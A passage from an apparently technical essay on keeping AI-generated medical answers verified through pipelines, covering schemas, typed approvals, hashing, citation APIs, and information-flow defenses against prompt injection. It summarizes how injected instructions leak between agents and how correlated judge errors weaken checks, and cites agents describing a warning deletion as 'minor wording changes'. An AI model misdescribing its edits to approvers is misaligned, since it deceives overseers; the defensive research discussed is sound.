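|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | "early March", 30 February | 1 March instead of 1 May |
| Whole number of milligrams from 1 to 20 | "a low dose", 500 | 10 instead of 5 |
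| "none", "raised" or "unknown" | "probably fine for most people" | "none" instead of "unknown" |
| Free text of up to 200 characters | Longer text | Any false sentence that fits |

A team can read all three values of the `risk` field before launch and decide what each will mean to a patient. A free-text field has too many possible values for that. Using only the 95 printable characters of English text, the number of possible 200-character strings has 396 digits, and putting the field inside a strict format hardly reduces it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that unwanted instructions from an incoming text still leaked into one agent's summaries at a rate of 63.7%, and concludes that JSON, the data format it used, doesn't stop content from spreading.

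The new field would not have corrected the medicine service's answer, because errors in the summary and the translation had already made "none" the natural choice. A required field for the age range at the summary stage would at least have made the model state one. But if a source gives no age range and the schema has no value such as "not stated", a required field forces the model to invent one.

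Engines also differ in how much of a schema they enforce. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six engines. On GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields, a small Llama model without constraints produced valid output for 38%. The best engine, Guidance, raised this to 69%. OpenAI's service accepted only 13% of these schemas but produced valid output for 92% of those it accepted. In a separate test of 45 schema features, XGrammar rarely rejected a schema but allowed invalid data for 38 features, compared with one for Guidance.

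These results date from early 2025, and the engines have probably improved. But an engine may still accept a schema without an error and ignore part of it. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output takes little time and doesn't rely on the engine.

### Valid outputs with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often the values inside a well-formed output are right in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answers with a human-verified value. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings, all given to the models as text so that their ability to process images or audio would not affect the result. The table shows the most accurate model for each kind of source, with the percentage of values it got right.

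| Source | Best model | Outputs that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Values with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 88.4 |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5 | 67.2 | 83.7 |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0 | 23.7 | 46.4 |

GPT-5.4's output on the Wikipedia passages fit the schema 99.97% of the time, but the whole answer was exactly right only 48.6% of the time.

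Not every mismatch is a falsehood. The exact score counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and it penalizes a correct list in a different order. An output that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values. The partial-credit column, which rewards overlapping words, is more forgiving but also gives some credit to false values. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could, and none of the models is among the leaders of late 2026. (The researchers' company has a model in the ranking, which came sixth overall.)

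Some of the errors are clear-cut but very hard to spot. In one meeting, participants gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". No schema could reject that value, since 25 to 35 is a valid age range. The error is also harder to notice in a table cell than in prose, where the surrounding sentence might make a wrong number look odd.

Enforcing the schema through constrained decoding barely affected these errors. For three models on the meeting transcripts, it changed the share of exactly correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%). The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, so truncation is one possible cause.

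### Do strict formats make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that requiring a strict format weakened models' reasoning. Will Kurt, a developer of constrained-decoding software, blamed the study's prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts and a schema with separate fields for reasoning and the answer. The Guidance engine raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on each task, and none of the other three engines lowered it.

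Later tests on smaller models had mixed results. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found large gains for most of five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Much of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers, such as writing a price as the number 4.98 instead of the string "$4.98". *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found large losses for models of similar size. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with and without enforcement.

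| Study | Model | Task | Format requested only in the prompt | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic problems | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| Chavan | Llama 3.2 1B | 14 data tasks | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Ray | Three models of 0.5B to 1.7B | Short puzzles | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Ray | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Calendar entries | 91.5 | 48.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Meeting transcripts | 23.7 | 27.0 |
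| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Meeting transcripts | 18.0 | 17.3 |

Enforcement makes more of the correct answers readable by a program, but it also causes the model to get some answers wrong. In Ray's puzzles, the models gave many correct answers in broken JSON when the format was not enforced. Counting only answers that a program could use, enforcement lowered accuracy from 12.0% to 11.0%, a much smaller drop than the table suggests.

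The kind of failure changed far more. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A parser stops malformed output, so the pipeline can retry, but a valid output with a wrong answer continues to the next stage.

The calendar test isolates the second effect, because the format was valid every time in both conditions. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model scheduled 180 minutes. A field limited to 15, 30 or 60 minutes would have excluded 180, though the model might then have picked 60.

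Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and imposing the format afterwards. When a fixed program reformatted the freely written calendar entries, accuracy stayed at 91.5%. But if a second language model does the formatting, the formatted answer needs its own check.

Enforcing a schema does little for models that already follow the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it changed the accuracy of tool calls by 0.0 points for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already well formed. The limited evidence on large models suggests that any effect, good or bad, is small. With a small model, a team has to test its own schema, and should score the values as well as the format. Chavan's scoring gave one model full marks for a task that included writing an email, although the body of the email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

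### Types that express more

A schema can require a value to be a number, but programming languages also have rules about which values can be used where. Mündler and colleagues built these rules into constrained decoding for TypeScript, a popular language for web applications. In one example, the model is about to pass `num`, a number, to a function that accepts only text. An engine that checks only grammar allows this, but the type-aware engine blocks it, leaving the model to write `num.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

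This matters because 94% of the errors that stopped the models' programs from compiling were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors. Across models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the new method cut compilation errors by more than half. The share of programs that did their task correctly rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60% of the tasks would now solve about 62% or 63%. When the task was to repair a program that did not compile, the gain was 37%. Code is a favourable case because programming languages have precise rules for what fits together, whereas English has no comparable rule that would stop a model from dropping an age limit.

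### Approval as a type

Types can also record that a check has taken place. Alexis King's *Parse, don't validate* (2019) compares two functions that test whether a list is empty. `validateNonEmpty` stops the program if the list is empty and otherwise returns nothing. `parseNonEmpty` makes the same test but returns the list as a new type, `NonEmpty`. A programmer can forget to call `validateNonEmpty` and the program will still compile, because no other code uses its result. If later functions accept only a `NonEmpty` list, forgetting `parseNonEmpty` causes a compile error.

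The medicine service can treat approval in the same way:

```
approve   : (Text, Source) -> ApprovedText, or an error
text_of   : ApprovedText -> Text
summarize : Text -> Text
deliver   : ApprovedText -> Delivery

approved = approve(draft, trial_report)
summary  = summarize(text_of(approved))

deliver(summary)                          # type error: summary is plain Text
deliver(approve(summary, trial_report))   # runs only if the summary passes
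```

Only `approve` can create an `ApprovedText`. The summarizer returns plain `Text`, so its summary of an approved draft is not approved. This is correct because summarizing does not preserve grounding. A programmer who summarizes after the check now gets an error, whereas the service in the original example delivered the unchecked text without warning.

Some functions may safely return `ApprovedText`, such as one that only enlarges the font. They belong in the same small module as `approve`, and whoever adds one must show that it preserves every property the check tested. A service with several checks also needs several types. Otherwise, text that has passed only the safety check could enter a stage that requires grounded text.

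This protection is weaker than that of a closed type. *Names are not type safety* (King, 2020) explains why, using the numbers from one to five as an example. A type that lists the five values cannot represent 6, but a type that wraps an ordinary integer can hold 6 if the function that creates it has a mistake. `ApprovedText` has to be a wrapper because no definition can list all the grounded texts. King compares such values to tokens that a trusted module issues, so their reliability depends on that module.

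The wrapper can fail if the check is wrong, because the type then records a mistaken verdict. It can also fail if the text inside an `ApprovedText` can still change, because the new text would keep the type without having been checked, so the value should be read-only.

Saving and loading are another weak point. King shows that a standard Haskell feature for reading values from text can create an empty list of type `NonEmpty`, bypassing the test. Similarly, if the medicine service saves answers with an "approved" label and trusts that label when loading them, a faulty program could put the label on any text. A safer loading function returns plain `Text`, which has to pass the check again.

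Types also protect only the code that uses them. Python, the usual language for AI software, does not enforce type annotations when a program runs, so a team needs a separate tool to find type errors. A language model reads every input as tokens, so its output is untyped text even if its whole prompt was approved.

### Typed messages between agents

When one agent reports to another, a schema can limit the report to closed types. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect agents from instructions hidden in web pages and other outside text. One agent reads the outside text but cannot act. It may send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second agent, which can act but never sees the text. The design also keeps lists of values short, since a long enough list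 of numbers could encode a message.

They tried the design on a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. The shopping agent normally reads customers' reviews before it buys. In the protected version, the reading agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. In all three cases, the design stopped every attack and the agents remained useful.

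Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave misleading values out of scope. If the reading agent scores a scathing review as 9, the buying agent cannot tell that the score is wrong. The restriction also discards anything the designer did not anticipate. A review that praises a pair of boots but warns that they run two sizes small might become an 8 and a 9, and the buying agent would order the wrong size. A field for fit would solve this, but only if the designer had thought to add one.

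The same restriction helps with ordinary handoffs. If a field must be "approved", "refused" or "pending", a model can't use it to describe a missing approval as a formality. A program should copy the field from one handoff to the next, because a model may drop it when rewriting the note, as Hu's experiments showed.

### Typed memory

An agent's stored notes need types for a similar reason, since a quotation, a guess and a verified fact look alike once they are all sentences in one file. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a memory called MEMIR that stores different kinds of record separately:

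- *Evidence* is the exact wording of a past conversation.
- *Cues* are names, times and topics that help the software find things.
- *Claims* are statements that the agent may treat as facts, and each must point to the evidence behind it.

A search may match any of these, but evidence and cues can contribute to an answer only through a linked claim. The software discards matches that lead to no claim. When a search in one example found both a plan to meet at 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m., MEMIR selected the later claim as the answer and kept the earlier one only as history.

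MEMIR averaged 48.26 out of 100 on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long conversations, compared with 40.68 for the best of five other memory systems. The gain was largest on questions the conversation didn't answer, where MEMIR scored 37.5 and the next best system scored 25.0. The agent still often answered when it should have declined. On another benchmark, MEMIR did worse than some competing systems on questions that require combining several facts. The comparisons used GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, and a language model graded the answers.

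The type requires every claim to have some evidence, but a language model writes the claim and chooses the evidence. If the evidence is "Joanna is working on a screenplay" and the claim is "Joanna has finished a screenplay", the record has the right form but the claim is unsupported. A grounding check on each claim would have to catch the mismatch.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) adds versions to such records. Each stored check applies to one exact version of an object and lists the versions of everything it depends on. If later evidence undermines a check that passed, the memory changes the check's status to failed or unknown. A language model maintains these records too, so it may omit a dependency.

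For the medicine service, this would correct the misleading entry under request number 4127. The two passes would appear under version 1, the English draft, with the edition of the trial report used for those checks. The Spanish table cell would appear as version 4, with no recorded checks.

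## Can approved content be carried to the reader unchanged?

A versioned record would show that the Spanish table cell had passed no checks, but it would not stop the medicine service from delivering the cell. The service also needs a rule that releases only text that passed. Software can check a finished text against a fingerprint stored beside the verdict. If a model is still writing the answer, ordinary code can insert the approved passage so that the model never rewrites it.

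### Tying a verdict to exact content

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody has published a way to find two different texts that share one. The medicine service could use it like this:

1. Finish the text, including the translation, the layout and any values from the patient's record.
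2. Convert it to an agreed *canonical form*, which fixes one way of writing content that could take several forms.
3. Run every check on that form.
4. Compute its digest and store it with the verdict, the version of the check and the digests of the sources.
5. Sign the record, so that a faulty or dishonest program without the key can't attach a "pass" to another text.
6. Just before delivery, compute the digest of the outgoing text, and release it only if the digest matches a record with a pass from every required check.

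*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for shared data files. The gate publishes a file only if a signed record has the verdict PASS and digests that match those of the exact bytes being published. In the medicine service, the digest of "Bleeding risk: none" would have matched no record, so the gate would not have published the cell.

Content has to be put into a canonical form before it is hashed, because the same data can be written as different bytes. `{"dose": 5, "unit": "mg"}` and `{"unit": "mg", "dose": 5}` hold the same data but have different digests, and *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) calls cryptographic protection meaningless without a rule for such cases. *ZeroGate* (2026), which issues signed approvals for single actions by AI agents, sorts field names before hashing. It keeps the order of lists, where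 order may matter, and rejects numbers and objects that its format can't represent faithfully.

Plain text needs similar rules because, for example, Unicode can encode "â" in two ways. But a canonical form can also erase differences in meaning. NFKC normalization turns "10⁵ cells" into "105 cells", so both texts would have the same digest, and approval of one would release the other. Delivering the canonical form itself is safest, because the service then checks, hashes and sends the same bytes.

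The record covers the text as it was when the hash was computed. The system in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) hashes the full details of an agent's action before it removes private fields from the copy it sends to another service. That order suits a log of what the agent did, but a release gate needs a hash computed after the last change, because the hash has to cover what the reader gets.

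The comparison in step 6 can itself have a gap. If a program hashes a stored file and then reopens it to send it, another process may have changed the file in between. The program should read the text into memory once, then hash and send that copy. This is the same early binding that fixes the file-system flaw.

### Approvals by people

A person's approval needs the same protection. If the service files an editor's approval under request 4127, that approval has the same weakness as the automatic verdicts filed under that number.

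Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often a similar gap occurs in ordinary software development. A reviewer approves one file, such as a list of commands that puts a new version of a website online. Those commands also read other files, which may determine who can change the site's data. Of 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public projects, 542 changed something that the approved run would read. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so its digest would still have matched.

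None of these changes involved an attacker. However, one project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose projects where the approved file relies on other files, so the figure doesn't apply to approvals in general.

Hashing every file that the run reads would close this gap, and a standing approval would then lapse on about one commit in ten. But it is difficult to list those files reliably. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to list them. The digest was correct in 61 of 62 records, but 16 runs on one deployment produced five different lists, and two of those runs left out all 42 files that defined what the deployment would create. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from a source that software can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs.

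For the medicine service, the list would include the answer, the dose filled in from the patient's record, the disclaimer and any images. The simplest way to cover them all is to hash the finished page the editor sees.

The software should display the page's actual text for approval, rather than a description of it, and store a digest of the displayed text. Hossen cites Weng's observation that coding agents themselves write the descriptions users approve. If an agent describes an edit that deletes a warning as "minor wording changes," the user approves that description without seeing the deletion.

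An approval can also depend on who will receive the text. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), which deals with reports of software flaws, ties each human approval to the digests of the evidence and the report, the intended recipients and an expiry date. A material change in the evidence, the recipients or the policy creates a new revision and cancels the approvals that depended on the old one. Under such a rule, a doctor's approval of a letter to a patient would not allow the hospital to send it to the patient's employer.

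### Letting ordinary code insert the words

A stored digest is no help when a model quotes an approved warning inside a new answer, since the answer as a whole has never passed a check. Yeung (2024), in *Deterministic Quoting*, proposes that the model should only choose the passage:

1. The software splits the sources into passages of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference.
2. The model receives the passages with their references and writes an answer, marking each quotation with a reference.
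3. Ordinary code discards whatever words the model wrote as the quotation, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.
4. The app shows the inserted passages in blue boxes, apart from the model's own prose.

Every word in a blue box therefore comes from the source. The model's own prose has no such guarantee, and the model can still choose an irrelevant passage. Yeung's team compared the method with an ordinary GPT-4 system on 60 questions. Answers with invented content outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to one, and answers with a relevant quotation rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of one answer. The test is too small to show that the method improves the surrounding prose, but the guarantee for the boxes follows from the design.

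The guarantee depends on what a reference points to. Yeung notes that a collection may contain several revisions of one document. If the reference is "Dosage guideline, section 2" and the publisher replaces that section, the same reference will lead to different words, just as `/tmp/X` can lead to a different file. Using the passage's digest as its reference avoids this, because a changed passage has a new digest.

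Placeholders serve the same purpose for fixed wording. The medicine service could tell the model to write `{WARNING_12}` and have code replace it with the approved warning. The model might leave the placeholder out, so the code should check that it is there. The code must also make the replacement after the last model in the pipeline has run, or a summarizer could shorten the warning. A Spanish reader then needs an approved Spanish version of warning 12, prepared in advance.

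### What citation functions guarantee

Several companies now build pointers to sources into their model interfaces. Willison considers Claude's version a way to get deterministic quoting without having to write the difficult parts. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that Claude writes its citations in a standard format, which software then turns into the cited text and its location.

The other functions return less of the source or leave more work to the developer. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* guides developers who build their own citations, and OpenAI's *File search* describes a ready-made tool. Google's *File search* and Cohere's *RAG Citations* describe comparable functions. The table shows what a developer gets from each.

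| Function | What the response contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citations | The cited words and their location, given as characters, pages or blocks | Whether a given claim has a citation at all |
| OpenAI, own format | A source ID that the model writes, with line numbers if the developer wants them | Whether the ID exists, which the developer's code must test |
| OpenAI, file search | The file's ID and name, and a position in the answer | Which passage the model used, unless the developer requests the search results |
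| Google, file search | Possibly citations to parts of the uploaded files | Whether there are any citations, since the response only "may include" them |
| Cohere, citations | The start and end of a span in the answer, and its sources | Whether the sources support that span |

Anthropic made the most explicit promise in May 2026, when it described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version of the page no longer has that sentence, but Anthropic states in a guide with sample code that the function returns no citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. A valid pointer ensures that the cited passage exists. Anthropic also says the cited passages support each claim, but the model chooses them and can choose badly, so the answer still needs a grounding check.

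OpenAI's guide includes the prompt instruction "Never invent source IDs", but a model can fail to follow it, so the guide also tells developers to validate the result before showing it.

Citations can also be hard to combine with enforced schemas. In May, Anthropic's interface rejected any request that used both. The November advice is to have Claude write one line per field and let code parse the lines, then check that each field has a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither.

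Later edits can break these pointers too. Cohere's start and end positions refer to the answer, and so does the position in OpenAI's file search. Steve, an OpenAI engineer, confirmed in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?* that the file search position marks where the citation should go. If a formatting stage deletes 100 characters near the beginning, every later citation points to the wrong words. The software has to attach the citations to the text before that stage or recalculate their positions afterwards.

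### Labels that follow a value through a program

Software can label each value an agent handles and keep the label attached as the value moves between tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each value by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. A value made from several others inherits all their restrictions. If one input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

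FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague:

1. The email tool returns the messages, which the software stores in a variable called `#read_emails_0`. The planning model sees only that name.
2. The model requests a message to the colleague with `#read_emails_0` as its content.
3. The software checks the labels against its policy, replaces the name with the stored emails and sends them.

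The colleague gets the emails word for word, because no model rewrote them. If the user wants a summary instead, a separate model without tool access writes one into another variable, which inherits the emails' labels.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a similar separation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may open a variable and accept tighter limits on its later actions.

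These systems are designed to resist attacks, and in Costa and colleagues' tests, enforcing the labels stopped every attack that violated the policies. However, the defenses also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Without enforcement, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across four simulated workplaces, while FIDES completed 61%, partly because the model confused variable names. With enforcement, the ordinary agent fell to 42% and FIDES to 50%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and widened FIDES's lead to 16 points.

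Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, point out that labels reduce the need for human approval. An agent built on the model o3-mini needed an average of 48.2 human approvals over a set of tasks when every consequential action required one. With FIDES, which requires approval only when an action violates the policy, the agent needed 18.8 and completed about as many tasks. But the researchers add that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because labels don't catch a model's own mistakes.

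That limitation matters for the medicine service. If the trial report is trusted, FIDES would label any summary of it as trusted too, including one that drops the age limit, because its labels record where a text came from and rewriting doesn't change that. A label that means "has passed the grounding check" must instead be removed whenever a model rewrites the text, as with the `ApprovedText` type.

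### Memory that keeps the original

A program that writes summaries for an agent's memory has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question. If it reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", the agent can't use the summary to decide whether a snack is safe. The memory can avoid some of these losses by storing each summary with a link to its source text, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues do in TierMem (*From Lossy to Verified*, 2026).

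TierMem divides the conversation history into pages of about 1,000 tokens, which never change, and links every summary to its source pages. A small model, the router, receives the question and the relevant summaries. If the router classifies the summaries as sufficient, the agent answers from them. Otherwise, the agent opens the linked pages. The table shows the results for LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations.

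| What the agent reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 seconds |
| Summaries, with original pages when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 seconds |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 seconds |

TierMem therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to summaries while reading 46% fewer tokens than an agent that always used the originals. Zhu and colleagues report a saving of 54.1%, but that figure excludes the tokens the router reads. The links account for a small part of the gain. Without them, the agent had to search all the pages, and accuracy fell to 83.6%.

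The router is the weak point because it sent the agent to the original pages for only 71.7% of the questions that needed them. For the rest, the agent relied on an inadequate summary even though the original text was one link away. For a known danger such as an allergy, it would be safer for the software to insert the original wording every time, as constraint pinning does with rules.

A memory's link to its evidence can also be lost. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a program that merged similar memories and rebuilt each one's accompanying data from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped everything else, including the count of earlier records supporting a memory, which a later stage needed for ranking. The developers now run an automated test that fails if merging loses this count. Even an intact link only makes the evidence available and doesn't ensure that the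 summary is true. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its memory system can always recover the source behind a stored statement, whether or not the generated summary is true.

### New versions of a source

If each verdict includes the digest of the source, a program can detect when a check has to run again. The commerce architecture mentioned earlier keeps separate hashes for the inputs and the result of a decision, so a change can be traced to one or the other. The table applies this to a stored answer from the medicine service.

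| Event | Text digest | Source digest | Check version | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader requests the stored answer | Same | Same | Same | Deliver it |
| A formatting stage edits the answer | New | Same | Same | Run every check again |
| The publisher changes the guideline | Same | New | Same | Run the grounding check again |
| The team replaces the grounding model | Same | Same | New | Run the grounding check again |

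A digest is more reliable here than a manually assigned version number, because a publisher may correct a page without changing its number. For a check that uses a language model, the version should cover the model, the prompt and the threshold, since changing any of them can change the verdict.

The new digest has to be computed from the publisher's current text, because a stored copy may not include later changes. Google's file search deletes an uploaded file after 48 hours but keeps the indexed version until someone removes it. If the publisher revises the text, the model can therefore keep citing the old version, and its citations will correctly match an outdated passage.

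### Where exact matching stops helping

A verdict tied to a text's digest can't be extended to a translation or summary, because any change in wording, even a harmless one, produces a different digest. *PP-Mark* (2026), a method for marking AI-generated images, issues a receipt for the exact pixels, so even a benign edit that alters them invalidates it. A looser fingerprint shared by similar images could tolerate such edits, but one receipt might then fit several different images. The problem is worse for text. "The trial found no increase in bleeding" and "The trial found no bleeding" differ by two words, and any similarity measure loose enough to tolerate ordinary rewording could treat them as equal.

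Translations therefore need their own verdicts and digests. This is practical for fixed wording. A service with 40 standard warnings in five languages can approve all 200 texts once and deliver them unchanged for years. It can't approve answers to new questions in advance.

An exact quotation can also mislead. Suppose a 72-year-old asks whether a medicine is safe for her, and the model writes "Yes, the trial is reassuring" above an approved quotation inserted word for word, "The trial found no increase in bleeding at 5 mg in adults under 65." The quotation does not support the answer, and she may not notice the age limit. A passage that begins "It is safe with alcohol" is even riskier if the preceding paragraph, which named the medicine, is missing. Yeung suggests storing nearby headings with each passage, which helps with the missing name but not with the misleading introduction.

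Finally, a matching digest shows only that the text is the same one that passed the check, and the check may have been wrong. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, makes this distinction for a program that searches records for passwords and other secrets. The program can miss a secret in a format it doesn't recognize, and its report will still have a valid signature. NovaFabric therefore lists the program used, the version of its rules and the places it searched. If the medicine service kept the same details about its checks, it could find every answer that a faulty check had approved and withdraw those still in storage. Until somebody discovered the fault, though, the gate would keep delivering the wrong answers unchanged.

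## Is a final check on the delivered text enough?

A service can use a fingerprint to release only text that has already passed a check, so if it writes new answers on demand, it has to check each one. The natural place for this check is after the last stage that can change the text, because the checked words are then the same ones the reader sees. The team then doesn't need to predict how a summarizer or translator might change a sentence.

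Even in the right place, a check may lack information it needs, and it still makes mistakes.

### What the final check needs

A final grounding check needs the original sources. The approved draft is a weaker substitute because comparing the delivered text with it can't reveal errors the draft already contained. The pipeline therefore has to keep the trial report available for the final check, even if the summary, translation and formatting stages don't use it.

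*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measured how well a final check works with and without the sources. The system retrieves passages, has a small language model answer from them, and then decides whether to release the answer. In 200 test cases, the decision was correct 96.0% of the time when the check had the passages and 69.5% when it didn't. The extra mistakes were mainly good answers that the check blocked, as the share of blocked answers rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. A more lenient check might instead pass claims it couldn't test.

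The check also has to work on the text in its final language and rendered form. Its input must include the context around a table cell, because "None" is a claim only when read with its headings, such as bleeding risk for the column and a particular medicine for the row. The input must also include the reader's question, because an answer like "Yes" means nothing without it.

A final check requires the finished text, which rules out streaming. The text also has to be checked again after every repair, as the MinTox and PLLuM cases showed.

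### Ten thousand drafts

Suppose a service writes 10,000 drafts, and 500 of them (5%) are bad. The later stages spoil 2% of the good texts and repair none of the bad ones. The service's check catches 90% of bad texts and wrongly blocks 3% of good ones, at whatever stage it runs.

If the service checks only the drafts, 50 bad ones pass, along with 9,215 good ones. The later stages then spoil 184 of the good ones, so readers receive about 234 bad texts. Even a perfect check on the drafts would leave 190 bad texts, because the later stages would still spoil 2% of the 9,500 good drafts.

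If the service checks only the finished texts, the check receives 690 bad ones (the original 500 and 190 spoiled ones) and lets 69 through. If it checks in both places, the second check receives the 234 bad texts from the first case and lets about 23 through, assuming the two checks err independently.

| Where the service checks | Bad texts delivered | Good texts blocked | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
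| Draft only | 234 | 285 | 10,000 |
| Finished text only | 69 | 279 | 10,000 |
| Both | 23 | 556 | 19,265 |

Moving the check from the draft to the end removes 70% of the bad texts without blocking more good ones. Adding a second check is a harder decision, since it blocks about six more good texts for each additional bad one it stops. That trade-off may be worthwhile for advice on doses but not for restaurant tips.

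The comparison assumes that the check works equally well on the draft and the final text, but a Spanish table may be harder to check than an English paragraph. If the draft check still catches 90% of bad texts, the final check results in fewer bad texts being delivered as long as it catches more than 66%.

Retries also change the figures. The final check blocks 900 texts, 621 bad and 279 good. Suppose the pipeline retries each one once, starting from the sources. If the new attempts are as good as the first ones were on average, they yield about 813 good texts and 6 bad ones. But the questions that led to bad answers may be hard. If all 621 answers come out bad again, the check lets 62 of them through, and the number of bad texts delivered rises from 69 to 131. A second retry would add another 56, so the limit on repeated correction matters here too.

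### When both checks make the same mistake

The figure of 23 is the least certain in the table because it assumes the second check catches 90% of the 50 bad drafts the first one missed. If the first check missed them because it doesn't distinguish "no bleeding" from "no increase in bleeding", a second check built on a similar model will probably miss them too.

Let m be the share of bad texts that each check misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that the second check misses a text that the first one missed is

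m + ρ(1 − m).

With m = 0.1, this is 10% when ρ = 0 and 100% when ρ = 1. The table shows the results for the example, assuming the same correlation when the checks wrongly block good texts. The middle row uses a correlation Kohli measured.

| Correlation between the checks' errors | Bad texts delivered | Good texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 556 |
| 0.39 | 41 | 450 |
| 1 | 68 | 285 |

If the checks make identical mistakes, using both is hardly different from checking only at the end.

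Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and a model's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

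k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges of this kind a team adds. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and their shared label was correct for 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would almost never agree on a wrong label.

Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The correlation also covers all labelling errors, whereas the example concerns missed faults. The 41 is therefore only an illustration of how quickly the benefit shrinks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat smaller loss for ten open models, which were worth 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

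Computer security has a well-known case of the same mistake. Dean and Hu proved that separate tests can't be completely secure, then proposed making an attack very unlikely by repeating them. After the usual `access()` and `open()`, the program would repeat the pair k times and confirm each time that it had opened the same file. An attacker would have to win 2k + 1 races in a row. If each race is independent and the attacker wins it with probability p, the chance of winning them all is about p²ᵏ⁺¹. With k = 7, the estimate was below one in 10¹⁵. They acknowledged that identical, independent races were unrealistic, but expected random delays to keep an attacker from timing every race correctly.

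A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) published a reply under the same main title. In 100 trials on each of three operating systems, the repeated check failed 92, 98 and 100 times. An attacker who could reliably win one race could win the others the same way, so the extra rounds added almost no protection. A version with a randomized sequence of calls failed too. Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs must never use `access()`.

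Multiplying two checks' failure rates assumes that the checks fail independently, which is as risky an assumption for accidental pipeline errors as for deliberate attacks. A team can test it by running both checks on the same 1,000 texts that it knows to be bad. If each check misses 100 and the misses are independent, about 10 texts should pass both. If 45 pass both, the correlation between the misses is about 0.39. The second check is more likely to fail on different texts if it is of a different kind, such as a search for the exact wording of a required warning or a reading by a pharmacist.

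### The accuracy of grounding checkers

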